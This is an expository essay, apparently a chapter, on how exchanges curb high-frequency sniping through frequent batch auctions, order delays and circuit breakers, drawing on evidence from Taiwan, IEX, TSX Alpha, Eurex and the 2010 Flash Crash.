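Actions are hardest to control when nobody can specify or undo the harm and waiting is dangerous, as when an agent sells a bank's assets during a panic. A fast check may miss a bad sale, and a delay may turn a good sale into a loss. The bank can cap how much the agent sells before a person has to take over, which limits the damage without slowing sales below the cap. Or it can leave the decision to people from the start and accept that they will sometimes act too late.

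## Process orders in batches

Batching is meant for markets where firms race to react to the same news and investors pay for the race. Budish and colleagues worked out in detail how an exchange could run frequent batch auctions, and most of the later debate is about their design.

### One auction, step by step

The exchange divides the trading day into short intervals, such as a tenth of a second. During an interval, traders send orders to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. They can change or withdraw these orders, and nobody else can see them yet. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares traders would buy and how many they would sell at each price. It picks the price at which the two totals meet, and every trade in the auction takes place at that price.

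Suppose seven orders are waiting when an interval ends, and the price comes out at $10.02.

| Order | Price limit | Shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | $10.04 | 300 | Buys 300 |
| Buyer B | $10.03 | 200 | Buys 200 |
| Buyer C | $10.00 | 100 | Waits for the next auction |
| Seller D | $10.00 | 200 | Sells 200 |
| Seller E, left over from an earlier interval | $10.02 | 100 | Sells 100 |
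| Seller F | $10.02 | 300 | Sells 150, and the rest waits |
| Seller G | $10.02 | 100 | Sells 50, and the rest waits |

At $10.01, buyers want 500 shares but only Seller D would sell, so only 200 could trade. At $10.02, there are enough sellers for all 500 to trade. Buyer A was willing to pay $10.04 but pays $10.02. Seller D would have accepted $10.00 but also gets $10.02.

Sellers E, F and G all asked for $10.02. Together they offer 500 shares, but after buying Seller D's 200, the buyers need only 300 more. Budish and colleagues would fill Seller E's order first, because it comes from an earlier interval. Sellers F and G then share the remaining 200 in proportion to the size of their orders, so each sells half of its order. It doesn't matter which of them was first within the interval, so traders have no reason to race, though they still have a reason to leave an offer standing for a long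 time.

Unfilled orders go into the next auction unless the trader withdraws them. Often nobody trades in an auction because the highest price any buyer offers is below the lowest price any seller will take. Seconds without a trade are already common. On a few randomly chosen days in 2011, Google's shares did not trade in 73% of seconds, and even SPY, a heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 index of American shares, did not trade in 14%.

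After each auction, the exchange announces the price, the number of shares traded, and the total supply and demand at each price. It tells each trader privately what happened to their order. The calculation is easy enough for an ordinary laptop, which always finished in under ten milliseconds when Budish and colleagues simulated auctions at the rate of messages seen in the Flash Crash.

### Why competition does not end the race

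Competition usually eliminates easy profits, so if sniping pays so well, one might expect more firms to take it up until there is no profit left.

Budish and colleagues checked this with two investments that follow the same index, the SPY fund in New York and a futures contract in Chicago. Over a minute, their prices move together almost perfectly. But in 2011 the typical correlation was only 0.10 over ten milliseconds, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.008 over one millisecond. On the afternoon of 9 August 2011, the contract jumped by about 2.5 index points before the fund's price moved. For a moment, anyone fast enough could buy the fund at the old price and sell the contract at the new one.

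Competition made firms much faster at this. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven milliseconds in 2011. But the median profit per opportunity hardly changed, staying at about 0.08 index points per unit. The number of opportunities rose and fell mostly with market volatility. Competition had not reduced the total profit available, which was roughly $75 million a year for this one pair of investments.

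A simple model explains why. Imagine a market where nobody has private information and the only cost of being a market maker is sniping. Competition then pushes the spread down until income from ordinary investors just covers the cost of being sniped:

number of investors' trades × half the spread = number of price jumps × (size of the jump − half the spread)

The formula leaves out jumps smaller than half the spread, since nobody gains from sniping after those.

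Suppose investors make 11 trades for every six-cent jump, and each trade is for 100 shares. The spread will be one cent. The market maker earns half a cent a share on each of the 11 trades, or 5.5 cents. The jump costs it six cents minus the half cent included in its quote, also 5.5 cents. With ten firms in the race, the market maker is sniped only nine times in ten, but it also gives up its own one-in-ten chance of sniping, so the jump still costs it the full 5.5 cents.

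This formula does not include the firms' speed. If every firm halves its reaction time, prices jump as often and as far as before, one firm still gets there first, and the spread stays at one cent. A firm can profit from buying faster equipment, but the firms gain nothing as a group when they all buy it. In the example, each jump is worth $5.50 on 100 shares, and firms keep joining the race or spending more on it until they have used up that money, all of which investors pay through the spread.

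The model also predicts that market makers will offer few shares at a time. If a market maker offers 1,000 shares instead of 100, each sniping costs it ten times as much, but few ordinary investors want to trade 1,000 shares at once. Large investors then have to accept worse prices.

Spending on speed can be very large. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago that cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, reported that firms now often measure the race in microseconds and even nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and estimated the sums involved to be on the order of $10 billion a year.

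Real market makers face other costs too, such as losses to better-informed traders. The model leaves these out to show that sniping would widen the spread even in an otherwise ideal market. It can't be used to measure how much of an actual spread comes from sniping.

### How batching turns speed into price

Under continuous trading, a market maker that is 0.1 milliseconds slower than its rivals loses every race, because their orders always arrive before its withdrawal.

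Now suppose the exchange runs an auction every 100 milliseconds. When news breaks, the market maker usually has time to withdraw its old offer before the auction. It is exposed only if the news comes so late in the interval that the rivals' orders arrive before the auction but its withdrawal does not. That window lasts 0.1 milliseconds, or 0.1% of the interval. If news is equally likely at any moment, the market maker is exposed in one race out of 1,000 instead of in every race.

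Even then the market maker usually loses little. Suppose the share has jumped to $10.06 and the market maker's offer to sell 100 shares at $10.02 is still there when the interval ends. Under continuous trading, the first sniper would buy them for $10.02. In the auction, nine snipers compete for the same 100 shares, and one who bids $10.03 loses to one who bids $10.04. They outbid one another until the price is about $10.06, so the market maker gets roughly what the shares are worth. Two snipers are enough to push the price up this way, but if the window is so short that only one gets in, that sniper still buys at the old price.

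The protection depends on how large the speed difference is relative to the interval between auctions. With an auction every millisecond, the same market maker would be exposed in 10% of races, so extremely frequent auctions give much less protection.

In practice the differences are often even smaller. A margin of ten microseconds was common in the London races that Aquilina and colleagues measured. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, a firm that trailed by that much would be exposed in only 0.01% of races.

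But London used continuous trading throughout, so they estimated the 17% saving without observing a batched market, and they assumed that batching would change nothing else. Testing that assumption requires an exchange that has tried both designs.

### Taiwan drops its auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It had run an auction every five seconds since 2014 and, according to the Taipei Times (2020), was the only major market still using such auctions throughout the day. The exchange expected continuous trading to be more efficient and to give investors more information before they traded.

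Taiwan changed its trading rules just after its shares had lost $340 billion in two weeks because of the pandemic, which made it hard to separate the effects of the two. To do so, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, matched each of the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with a South Korean one of similar size, trading volume and volatility, because South Korea had a similar early pandemic but did not change its trading rules. They also left out February, March and April 2020, and compared the three months before that period with the three months after it.

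If Budish and colleagues are right, continuous trading should have increased adverse selection, the loss market makers take when trading with better-informed or faster traders. Indriawan and colleagues measured this loss by how far the price had moved against the market maker 15 seconds after a trade. The loss rose from 0.047% of the price to 0.084%. The pandemic may have caused much of that rise, but the loss still rose 36% relative to the Korean shares.

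The other part of the spread, which covers market makers' remaining costs and their profits, fell by 11%. This may be because market makers can now immediately sell unwanted shares they have just bought, instead of waiting up to five seconds for the next auction. If so, batching has a drawback that the simple model leaves out.

Together, the two changes made trading about 5% more expensive for investors. Someone who bought shares for 100,000 Taiwan dollars had been paying about 112 dollars in trading costs under the auctions, and continuous trading added only about six. The increase came from the most heavily traded shares, where races are probably most common. In shares that traded less often, other trading costs fell enough to cancel out the extra adverse selection.

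These results fit the theory rather well. Aquilina and colleagues attributed about a third of all adverse selection in London to sniping. The 36% rise in Taiwan means that the new losses were about 27% of the new total, which is fairly close to the London share. But Indriawan and colleagues did not observe the races, so some of the rise could come from traders with real private information who can now act on it sooner. Taiwan's five-second auctions were also 50 times as long as the tenth-of-a-second version, so the results there may overstate both the benefits and the costs of the shorter auctions.

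Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and finds that continuous trading brought narrower spreads, more trading and more stable prices. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with a stake in the answer, but Hong Kong might be as good a comparison as South Korea.

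The Korean comparison still deserves more weight because it matched companies one by one and its main results held when Indriawan and colleagues put the pandemic months back in. But such a basic disagreement is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a single event in the middle of a crisis.

Both sides agree that trading volume rose, but the rise could come from cheaper trading or from more sniping, since each sniping is also a trade. A later abstract of the same study, in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), reports that some ordinary trading disappeared and a larger amount of sniping replaced it. Exchanges earn fees on both, so they have little reason to give up continuous trading.

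### Does the race move to the end of the interval?

Critics of batching often say that traders will race to be last, because someone who waits until just before the auction can use the newest information and reveal nothing to rivals. In Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on high frequency trading* (2013), a trader describes this happening in exchanges' existing opening and closing auctions, which show a provisional price while orders are coming in. Traders hold back their real orders, and faster firms wait even longer to see what the others do. The trader calls the provisional price "pretty much garbage" until a few milliseconds before the auction.

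This is a good argument against auctions that show a provisional price. Budish and colleagues agree that orders shouldn't be displayed before the auction. Their version keeps orders secret until the auction is over, so a trader who waits learns nothing about rivals' orders.

Even when orders are secret, firms have some reason to wait before sending them, because news from other markets keeps arriving. A firm that can send an order 0.1 milliseconds before the interval ends knows slightly more than one that must send it 0.2 milliseconds before. But firms can also send an order early and change it later, so the faster firm has only a small advantage, which applies to news that arrives between those two times.

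An exchange can also end the interval at an unpredictable time, so that anyone who waits too long may miss the auction. Flanagan (2014) noted in *Batch Auctions Could Combat HFT* that Turquoise, a London Stock Exchange trading platform, already ran a random auction.

### Slower news

Under continuous trading, a single trade can move the price at any moment. With an auction every tenth of a second, the average delay before news can affect a trade is 50 milliseconds. In Taiwan, the average delay was two and a half seconds.

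A 50-millisecond wait hardly matters to an investor who plans to hold a share for years. Budish and colleagues argue that such investors are better off with batching unless such a short wait harms them a lot, and it is hard to see why it would. The news that firms race over is usually already public. If the index has already jumped in Chicago, the first sniper in New York adds almost no new information.

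Evidence from Taiwan only slightly supports the critics. Indriawan and colleagues tested how predictable prices were and how quickly individual shares caught up with the market. After the switch to continuous trading, some measures improved, some got worse and others did not change. If auctions 50 times longer than the proposed tenth of a second did no clear harm to prices, the proposed ones are unlikely to do much harm.

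### Batching next to markets that never stop

Batch auctions are harder to run when other exchanges continuously trade the same shares or closely related assets. Suppose a trader wants to sell SPY on a batching exchange and buy the matching contract in Chicago. The trader can buy the contract immediately, but won't know for up to a tenth of a second whether the sale went through. If the trader buys the contract first, the sale may fail, but if the trader waits for the auction, the contract's price may rise.

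This risk would shrink if all the exchanges held their auctions at the same moments. Light takes about 135 milliseconds to travel around the Earth, so if the time between auctions were comfortably longer than that, traders everywhere could know the results of one auction before the next. But it would be very difficult to get competing exchanges in several countries to agree on this, and an exchange that starts batching alone still faces the risk.

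A second difficulty is that American rules forbid an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Suppose an auction on its own would produce a price of $10.03 while another exchange displays offers at $10.01. Budish and colleagues would let the batching exchange add those offers to its own supply and recalculate the price, which might then be $10.02. The exchange would buy the shares at $10.01, pass them to the buyers in the auction and divide the savings among everyone whose order it filled.

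In 2014, a round trip to the four main American exchanges took a message about half a millisecond, so some of the outside offers might be gone by the time the order arrived. The simplest remedy is to leave some buyers' orders partly unfilled, which is inconvenient but seems manageable.

A bigger problem is that one exchange can protect only the orders that traders send to it, so market makers on the continuous exchanges remain exposed to snipers. Budish and colleagues left open how investors and market makers would divide themselves between batch and continuous exchanges, which matters because an auction with few orders is of little use.

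Several trading platforms in Europe already do something similar. They run periodic auctions, which collect orders for a short time and execute them at one price, alongside exchanges that trade continuously. Part of the growth in these auctions came from regulation, so it doesn't prove that investors prefer batching. In 2018 the European Union began to cap trading on platforms that hide orders before they execute, and some of this trading moved to periodic auctions. Traders who wanted to avoid revealing large orders had a reason to use the auctions even if they didn't care about sniping.

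It is also hard to tell from these auctions whether batching makes trading cheaper. Indriawan and colleagues warn that different kinds of traders may choose different designs when both are available. If patient investors prefer the auctions, costs there will look low because of who is trading, and the continuous exchanges may look worse because those investors have left. They expect the same difficulty with Cboe, an American exchange operator that received permission in 2021 to run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Taiwan's switch avoids this problem because nearly all trading took place on one exchange and everyone had to move at once.

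### No time for a person to step in

Batch intervals of a tenth of a second are too short for a human to intervene. Even Taiwan's five-second intervals would rarely have been long enough for someone to understand a problem, decide what to do and withdraw the orders.

Batching may still make markets more stable in other ways. It leaves time for software checks, and Budish and colleagues expect it to reduce sudden price jumps, because market makers who fear sniping less should offer more shares. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that jumps are rare in shares with plenty of offers at every price. But when the auctions ended in Taiwan, the number of shares on offer at the best prices fell by only about 3%, a drop barely distinguishable from chance.

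Processing orders in batches would not stop a malfunctioning program. Knight Capital's program ran for 45 minutes. An exchange with an auction every tenth of a second would have held about 27,000 auctions in that time, and the program could have bought unwanted shares in every one.

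## Delay each order by a fixed or random time

An exchange that doesn't want to run auctions can keep continuous trading and make orders wait before it processes them. This is a much smaller change than batching. Its effect depends mainly on which messages have to wait.

Suppose news breaks, a sniper's order reaches the exchange at time *s*, and the market maker's withdrawal arrives at time *m*. The sniper wins if *s* is earlier than *m*. A symmetric delay of length *d* adds the same wait to both, so the sniper wins if

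*s* + *d* < *m* + *d*, which is the same as *s* < *m*

The same firm wins as before, only slightly later. An asymmetric delay that spares withdrawals adds the wait only to the sniper's order:

*s* + *d* < *m*

The sniper now has to be ahead by more than *d*. A delay of three milliseconds is at least 300 times as long as the usual winning margin in the London races, so the market maker would nearly always avoid being sniped.

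Trading venues have tried many versions:

| Venue | Delay | Which messages wait |
|---|---|---|
| IEX (American shares, 2013) | 350 microseconds | All orders, but not the automatic repricing of some orders already there |
| ParFX (currencies, 2013) | 20 to 80 milliseconds | Each incoming order, for its own random time |
| EBS (currencies, 2013) | 1 to 3 milliseconds | Incoming orders, which EBS collects and then processes in random order |
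| Aequitas NEO (Canadian shares, 2015) | 3 to 9 milliseconds | High-frequency traders' orders to trade immediately |
| TSX Alpha (Canadian shares, 2015) | 1 to 3 milliseconds, random | All orders except large offers that wait for someone to accept them |
| Eurex (options, 2019) | 1 or 3 milliseconds | Only orders that would trade immediately |

### What students paid for speed

Trading firms keep their spending on speed secret, so it is hard to see whether a delay reduces it. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican (2019) studied the question in a small laboratory market at the University of Toronto. Fifty-six students played 28 rounds that counted, mostly in groups of three. In each round, an outdated offer worth 100 coins appeared, and the first student whose order arrived took all of it, unless a computer playing the market maker withdrew the offer first. The computer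 took five seconds on average to withdraw it.

The students' orders also took five seconds on average, unless the students paid to speed them up. Each round they received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. Spending all of them cut the average to between half a second and two seconds, depending on their group's technology.

Students spent 75% of their coins on speed both without a delay and with a fixed symmetric delay of one, three or five seconds. With an asymmetric delay, which did not apply to the computer, they spent about 60%. Making the asymmetric delay two seconds longer cut spending by a further 8%.

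That is a modest cut for such a large handicap. A five-second asymmetric delay gave the computer a 63% chance of withdrawing the offer before any student's order could arrive. In the other 37% of rounds, the students still had to beat each other. A student with the best technology and two slow rivals could raise the chance of winning from 9% to 28% by spending everything. That increase was worth 19 coins on average and cost 10 or 20.

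The computer never changed its prices, so the experiment can't show how delays affect spreads. It also leaves out firms that are both snipers and market makers. *Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) uses a theoretical model that includes such firms and finds that longer delays can make them want more speed. The laboratory result is therefore good evidence that symmetric delays have little effect on the race, but weaker evidence that asymmetric delays would cut real firms' spending by a fifth.

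### Random order in currency trading

Currency platforms added explicit delays before stock exchanges did, according to Peng, Guo and Meng in *IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection*. In April 2013 ParFX began holding each incoming order for a random time between 20 and 80 milliseconds. That August its competitor EBS introduced a "latency floor", which collects orders for one, two or three milliseconds and then processes them one at a time in random order. A batch auction would instead set a single price for all of them.

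Random waits make small speed advantages nearly worthless. Suppose two firms race on ParFX, and one is five microseconds faster. Without the delay, the faster firm would always win. If every wait between 20 and 80 milliseconds is equally likely, it wins about 50.01% of the time.

In the Toronto laboratory, random symmetric delays did not significantly reduce spending on speed. But those delays differed by at most a few seconds, about the same as the lead a student could buy. On ParFX, the range of the random delay is 12,000 times the five-microsecond lead, so paying for such a lead makes no sense.

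Random order helps the market maker much less. If the market maker enters the draw with nine snipers, it still loses nine times out of ten, as it would in a race among equally fast firms. The winner also trades at the old price, whereas in a batch auction the snipers would bid against each other. So firms could stop buying faster equipment, but investors would still pay for sniping through the spread.

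A lottery also encourages firms to send duplicate orders. If one of the nine snipers sends ten copies of its order and everyone else sends one message, its chance of coming first rises from one in ten to more than one in two. A platform can prevent this by drawing among firms instead of orders. It can also protect market makers by exempting their cancellations from the delay. Khapko and Zoican list a Thomson Reuters platform that in 2016 applied a random delay of up to three milliseconds to everything except cancellations.

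### IEX and its pegged orders

IEX, the stock exchange made famous by Michael Lewis's 2014 book *Flash Boys*, delays orders by sending them through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) point out in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* that pegged orders make this delay asymmetric in practice, though people often describe it as symmetric.

The exchange automatically changes the price of a pegged order when prices elsewhere change. Suppose other exchanges show offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell it at $10.02, and an investor has a hidden pegged order on IEX to sell at the midpoint, $10.01. Then those prices jump to $10.06 and $10.08. A sniper sees the jump and sends IEX an order to buy at $10.01. IEX needs about 300 microseconds to learn of the change and move the investor's order to $10.07. The sniper's order spends 350 microseconds in the cable, so it arrives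 too late to buy at $10.01.

Orders with a fixed price don't get this protection. If a market maker on IEX openly offers shares at $10.02, its request to withdraw the offer has to go through the same cable as the sniper's order, so the race is unchanged. But about 80% of IEX's trading in 2017 was in hidden orders, according to *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017). Good results at IEX are therefore poor evidence for delaying everyone equally.

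The cable did not fully protect even pegged orders. A price change often takes much longer than 350 microseconds to spread across exchanges, and a sniper who recognizes the pattern can trade before the change is complete. Between January and July 2014, the share of midpoint orders on IEX that traded just before the price moved against them rose from 3% to 11%. IEX responded with a formula that forecasts such changes. The 2017 version counted how many of eight other exchanges still showed the best price and how many had just stopped showing it. When a change looked likely, IEX restricted trading against some pegged orders for up to two milliseconds.

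To test whether this works, Peng and colleagues compared IEX with nine other American exchanges in early 2017. In shares of small and medium-sized companies, traders who left orders on IEX lost less to later price changes than those who left them on most other exchanges. In shares of the largest companies, this was true only for about the first five seconds after a trade. However, IEX may attract investors who know less about where prices are going, in which case orders left there would lose less even without a delay.

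*Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) uses a better comparison. When IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016, it switched shares over in alphabetical order. A company's place in the alphabet has little to do with how its shares trade, so Hu could compare shares that had switched with those that hadn't. Trading costs fell by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points, or $1.80 to $2.90 on a $10,000 trade.

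This is the best evidence in IEX's favour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. IEX had already been using its cable since 2013, as a private trading platform. When it became an exchange, brokers elsewhere also had to take its displayed prices into account. Only about 2% of American share trading takes place on IEX, so a large effect on the whole market is a little surprising.

### Offers that vanish on TSX Alpha

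The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha relaunched on 21 September 2015 with a random delay of one to three milliseconds. Market makers could avoid the delay by paying a higher fee and offering at least a minimum number of shares, usually 500 or 700. They could then withdraw those offers without waiting.

Suppose an investor wants 2,000 shares, and four exchanges, including Alpha, each offer 500 at $10.02. The investor's broker sends each exchange an order for 500 at the same time. Three of the orders execute immediately, but Alpha delays the fourth. During the delay, the market maker at Alpha sees the other three trades, guesses that a big buyer is pushing up the price, and withdraws its offer. The investor gets 1,500 shares and pays more for the rest.

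Chen and colleagues measured how often this happened in the shares of 232 large Canadian companies, using bursts of trading that used up all the shares at the best price. Before the relaunch, 15% of the shares on offer at Alpha at the start of such a burst disappeared without being traded. Afterwards, 66% did. On the other exchanges they studied, the figure stayed the same or fell.

The exemption almost certainly caused the increase. Nearly all of it came when exempt offers were present on Alpha. In stocks with a 500-share minimum, orders of at least that size made up 22% of cancelled volume before the relaunch and more than 90% after it.

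Market makers' revenue on Alpha rose by 1.23 Canadian cents a share, after subtracting what they lost to price changes in the 20 seconds after a trade. Investors trading there paid 0.58 cents a share more, after counting a new rebate. On the other exchanges, market makers lost an extra 0.2 to 0.3 cents a share to price changes, because more of their trades were now with the large investors Alpha's market makers had avoided.

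### Two verdicts on the same exchange

It is less clear whether the relaunch made trading more expensive in Canada as a whole. Chen and colleagues found that it did. Across the four exchanges they studied, the displayed spread rose by 0.24 cents, from an average of about 3.5 cents. The effective spread, which is based on actual trade prices, rose by 0.17 cents.

Canada's investment industry regulator, IIROC, and the Bank of Canada studied the same event together and reached a different conclusion. Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, compared 240 Canadian companies with American ones of similar size and share price. They found no material change in trading costs, apart from weak evidence that the effective spread had fallen by 0.6 basis points from an average of 13.5. The average trade grew by about 5%, which they attribute to Alpha's minimum order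 sizes. IIROC concluded that the redesign had not harmed Canadian markets, according to Mondo Visione's *IIROC Study Of Speed Segmentation On Exchanges* (2018).

The disagreement is small in money terms. Chen and colleagues found that the effective spread, measured relative to the share price, rose by only 0.16 basis points. For someone who buys C$10,000 of shares and later sells them, that adds 16 cents to the cost, while Anderson and colleagues' estimate would save the same person 60 cents. Both amounts are small compared with the total cost of about C$13.50.

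Anderson and colleagues had better data, which covered every Canadian trading venue and identified the trading desk behind each order, so they could tell which orders came from private investors. The main group of exchanges increased its share of private investors' trading from 69% to 76%, whereas its share should have fallen if Alpha had been luring these harmless customers away from other exchanges. But the Toronto exchange's owner closed another trading platform on the day of the relaunch, and that platform's customers had to trade elsewhere, so the increase is weaker evidence than it looks.

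Chen and colleagues also used American companies as a comparison, and they give good evidence that the delay raised costs, rather than the new fee structure Alpha adopted at the same time. Three other Canadian venues had adopted the same structure between 2011 and 2013, and spreads did not consistently widen after any of those changes.

They also found that spreads widened only in shares where a trade often uses up everything at the best price. These are mostly expensive shares with few offers, and their displayed spreads widened by roughly 0.4 cents more than those of other shares. An average over all companies could easily hide this. So the delay likely made some shares more expensive to trade but probably made little difference to most Canadian investors.

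### Is it unfair to withdraw an offer during the delay?

Before the relaunch, Doug Clark warned Ontario's securities regulator that market makers on Alpha would withdraw offers when they saw trades elsewhere. Soon after the relaunch, Iven Bryer of the trading-technology firm Fidessa told Markets Media that this seemed to be happening to larger orders. Large investors felt that Alpha was displaying shares they couldn't buy.

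Peng and colleagues defend IEX by arguing that market makers have always withdrawn offers. In mid-2002, traders in one popular American fund cancelled orders nearly five times as often as they executed them. An older system linking American exchanges gave market makers up to 30 seconds to respond to an order from another exchange. These examples show that the practice is older than speed bumps, but they don't justify a rise from 15% to 66%.

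A better defence is that market makers who can avoid bad trades can afford to offer better prices. In *Asymmetric speed bumps*, Baldauf and Mollner (2019) expect competition between market makers to pass much of the benefit on to investors.

On Alpha this mostly didn't happen. Its market makers matched the best price in Canada 36% of the time, down from 60%, and almost never offered a better price than everyone else. Chen and colleagues explain convincingly that a market maker who alone offers the best price is the first to receive a large order, so it gets no warning from earlier trades elsewhere. To benefit from the delay, it has to offer the same price as others and let them trade first.

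The effect of a withdrawal also depends on what the market maker is reacting to. If an index has just jumped in Chicago, withdrawing an outdated offer only denies a sniper a profit. If the market maker is reacting to the first three-quarters of an investor's own order, the investor gets a worse price on the rest. Baldauf and Mollner accept some of the second kind of withdrawal because it helps keep spreads narrow. But in their model it also reduces the profits of investors who do research, so those investors do less research and prices become less informative.

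A fixed delay makes the complaint much weaker. If Alpha always delayed orders by two milliseconds, a broker could send that part of the order two milliseconds early, and all four parts would execute together. With a random delay of one to three milliseconds, that part might execute up to a millisecond too early or too late, and a fast market maker can react in that time. Anderson and colleagues found that institutional investors who were heavy users of Alpha adapted by sending fewer orders to several exchanges at once. A larger share of their orders executed, but they paid slightly more.

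Some people also object that delaying only some orders is unfair. Baldauf and Mollner answer that asymmetric delays distinguish between types of order and not between people. This isn't true of Aequitas NEO, which singles out high-frequency traders. On Alpha anyone could pay for the exemption, but in practice only fast firms could use it. Chen and colleagues found that slower market makers earned 0.65 cents a share less on Alpha than on a similar exchange without a delay.

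### Eurex's three milliseconds

The German exchange Eurex trades options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. In June 2019 it began delaying orders for options on French shares by three milliseconds if they would trade immediately. It doesn't delay other orders or cancellations. The rival exchange Euronext traded options on many of the same companies without such a delay, so *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) compared the two.

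Over the two months before and after the change, the displayed spread on Eurex narrowed by about 1.6% of the option's price relative to Euronext. The effective spread narrowed by 0.6% of the price. Spreads on these options are wide, averaging about 16% of the price, so this is a moderate improvement. Trading volume on Eurex fell by about 5%.

But some traders may have moved from Eurex to Euronext because of the delay, which would bias a comparison between the two exchanges. Le Moign therefore also compared both exchanges with a third group, options on companies that only Euronext covered. Relative to that group, displayed spreads narrowed by 8.5% of the price on Eurex and 7.2% on Euronext. The number of options on offer at the best price rose by 17% on Eurex and 24% on Euronext.

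Le Moign concludes that the delay helped both exchanges, perhaps because traders who had arranged deals privately began to compete openly. That is possible, but such a large improvement on the exchange that changed nothing is suspicious. The third group covered only 25 companies. If their options became harder to trade that summer for some other reason, the options on both exchanges would seem to have improved. I trust the gap between the two exchanges more because it doesn't depend on the third group. That gap is smaller, at 1.2% of the price, and is close to the first estimate.

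The delay seems to have deterred fast traders. Le Moign treats trades within ten microseconds of each other as a rough sign of high-frequency trading. These trades' share of volume barely changed on Eurex, from 17% to 16%, but rose from 26% to 35% on Euronext. Eurex was evidently satisfied, because by February 2022 it had extended the delay to all its options on shares and share indices.

### Betting during a match

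Sniping also happens in sports betting. On the betting exchange Betfair, customers bet against each other, and one may offer odds against a team just before it scores. After the goal, anyone who reacts quickly can accept the outdated odds. Betfair delays new bets during a match, which gives customers some time to withdraw outdated odds.

*Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that when Betfair lengthened this wait, the gap between the odds on each side narrowed, customers offered larger bets, and both the number of orders and the amount of betting increased. Betfair had already delayed bets for more than a decade, so these results don't just reflect the novelty of a new rule. They suggest that a longer delay can attract more customers than it puts off, at least where the main danger is a public event such as a goal.

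### Why delays help some markets more than others

Whether a delay makes a whole market better off depends partly on whose orders market makers avoid. If they avoid a sniper, the trade doesn't happen and nobody else bears the loss, but a large investor they avoid still wants the shares and buys them from somebody else. Suppose market makers on each of four exchanges fill 100 orders and lose money on 30. If those on one exchange avoid 21 of their 30 losing orders, and the investors split evenly among the other three exchanges instead, each of those now has 37 losing orders. The first exchange looks much better, but the total loss is the same.

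This probably explains much of the difference between Alpha and Eurex. The same share trades on many Canadian exchanges, so a trade on one of them is a useful warning to a market maker on another. Options trade much less often. In 2019 Eurex had about 1,600 trades a day in all French share options, while French shares traded more than 323,000 times a day on Euronext. An options market maker therefore probably worries most about a jump in the underlying share's price, which is public news.

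A rule can also target snipers directly. Since 2016 Aquis, a European share-trading platform, has banned firms that trade for their own profit from accepting other people's offers. Aramian and Comerton-Forde compare the ban to an infinite delay. They cite a study by Qu that found spreads on Aquis fell by 11% and the number of shares on offer at the best European price doubled, with no harm to other exchanges. Large investors can still trade on Aquis, so the ban doesn't push them onto other exchanges in the same way.

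Mostly smaller exchanges have tried delays in share trading, because large ones earn a lot from fast traders, who may leave for undelayed rivals. Alpha's market share fell from 15% to about 4% in the week after its relaunch and recovered to only 8 or 9% by December. Aramian and Comerton-Forde think results from such small exchanges don't show what would happen if every exchange adopted delays. If every exchange delayed market orders by a different random time, brokers would find it very hard to execute the parts of a large order at the same time.

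## Pause the loop when it behaves abnormally

Batch auctions and order delays apply even when nothing is wrong. A circuit breaker interrupts trading only when the market crosses a set threshold, so ordinary trades don't have to wait. But someone has to choose a threshold that reliably indicates trouble.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars in value. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. The company's program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of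 those traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this filled the order.

This rule turned the sale into a decision loop because each minute's volume included the program's own sales and any resales by the firms that bought from it. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000 because firms are passing the same contracts back and forth, such a program raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even though nobody new wants to buy. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints one of the official lessons, that high volume doesn't reliably show that a market can absorb a large order.

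The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At first, fast trading firms and other investors bought them. Some of the buyers sold shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. But the firms that buy and resell within the day could take on only a limited number of contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what they had offered to buy that morning.

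At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The CME had designed it to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders. These orders sell once the price falls to a set level, so each sale can lower the price and trigger the next. The safeguard stopped trading when such a chain would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders could send, change and cancel orders, but no orders executed. Trading then restarted with an auction. The price stabilized and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the fall.

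The pause did not cover shares or the funds that hold them, and some of these kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from private investors' orders, including stop-loss orders that sold at absurd prices.

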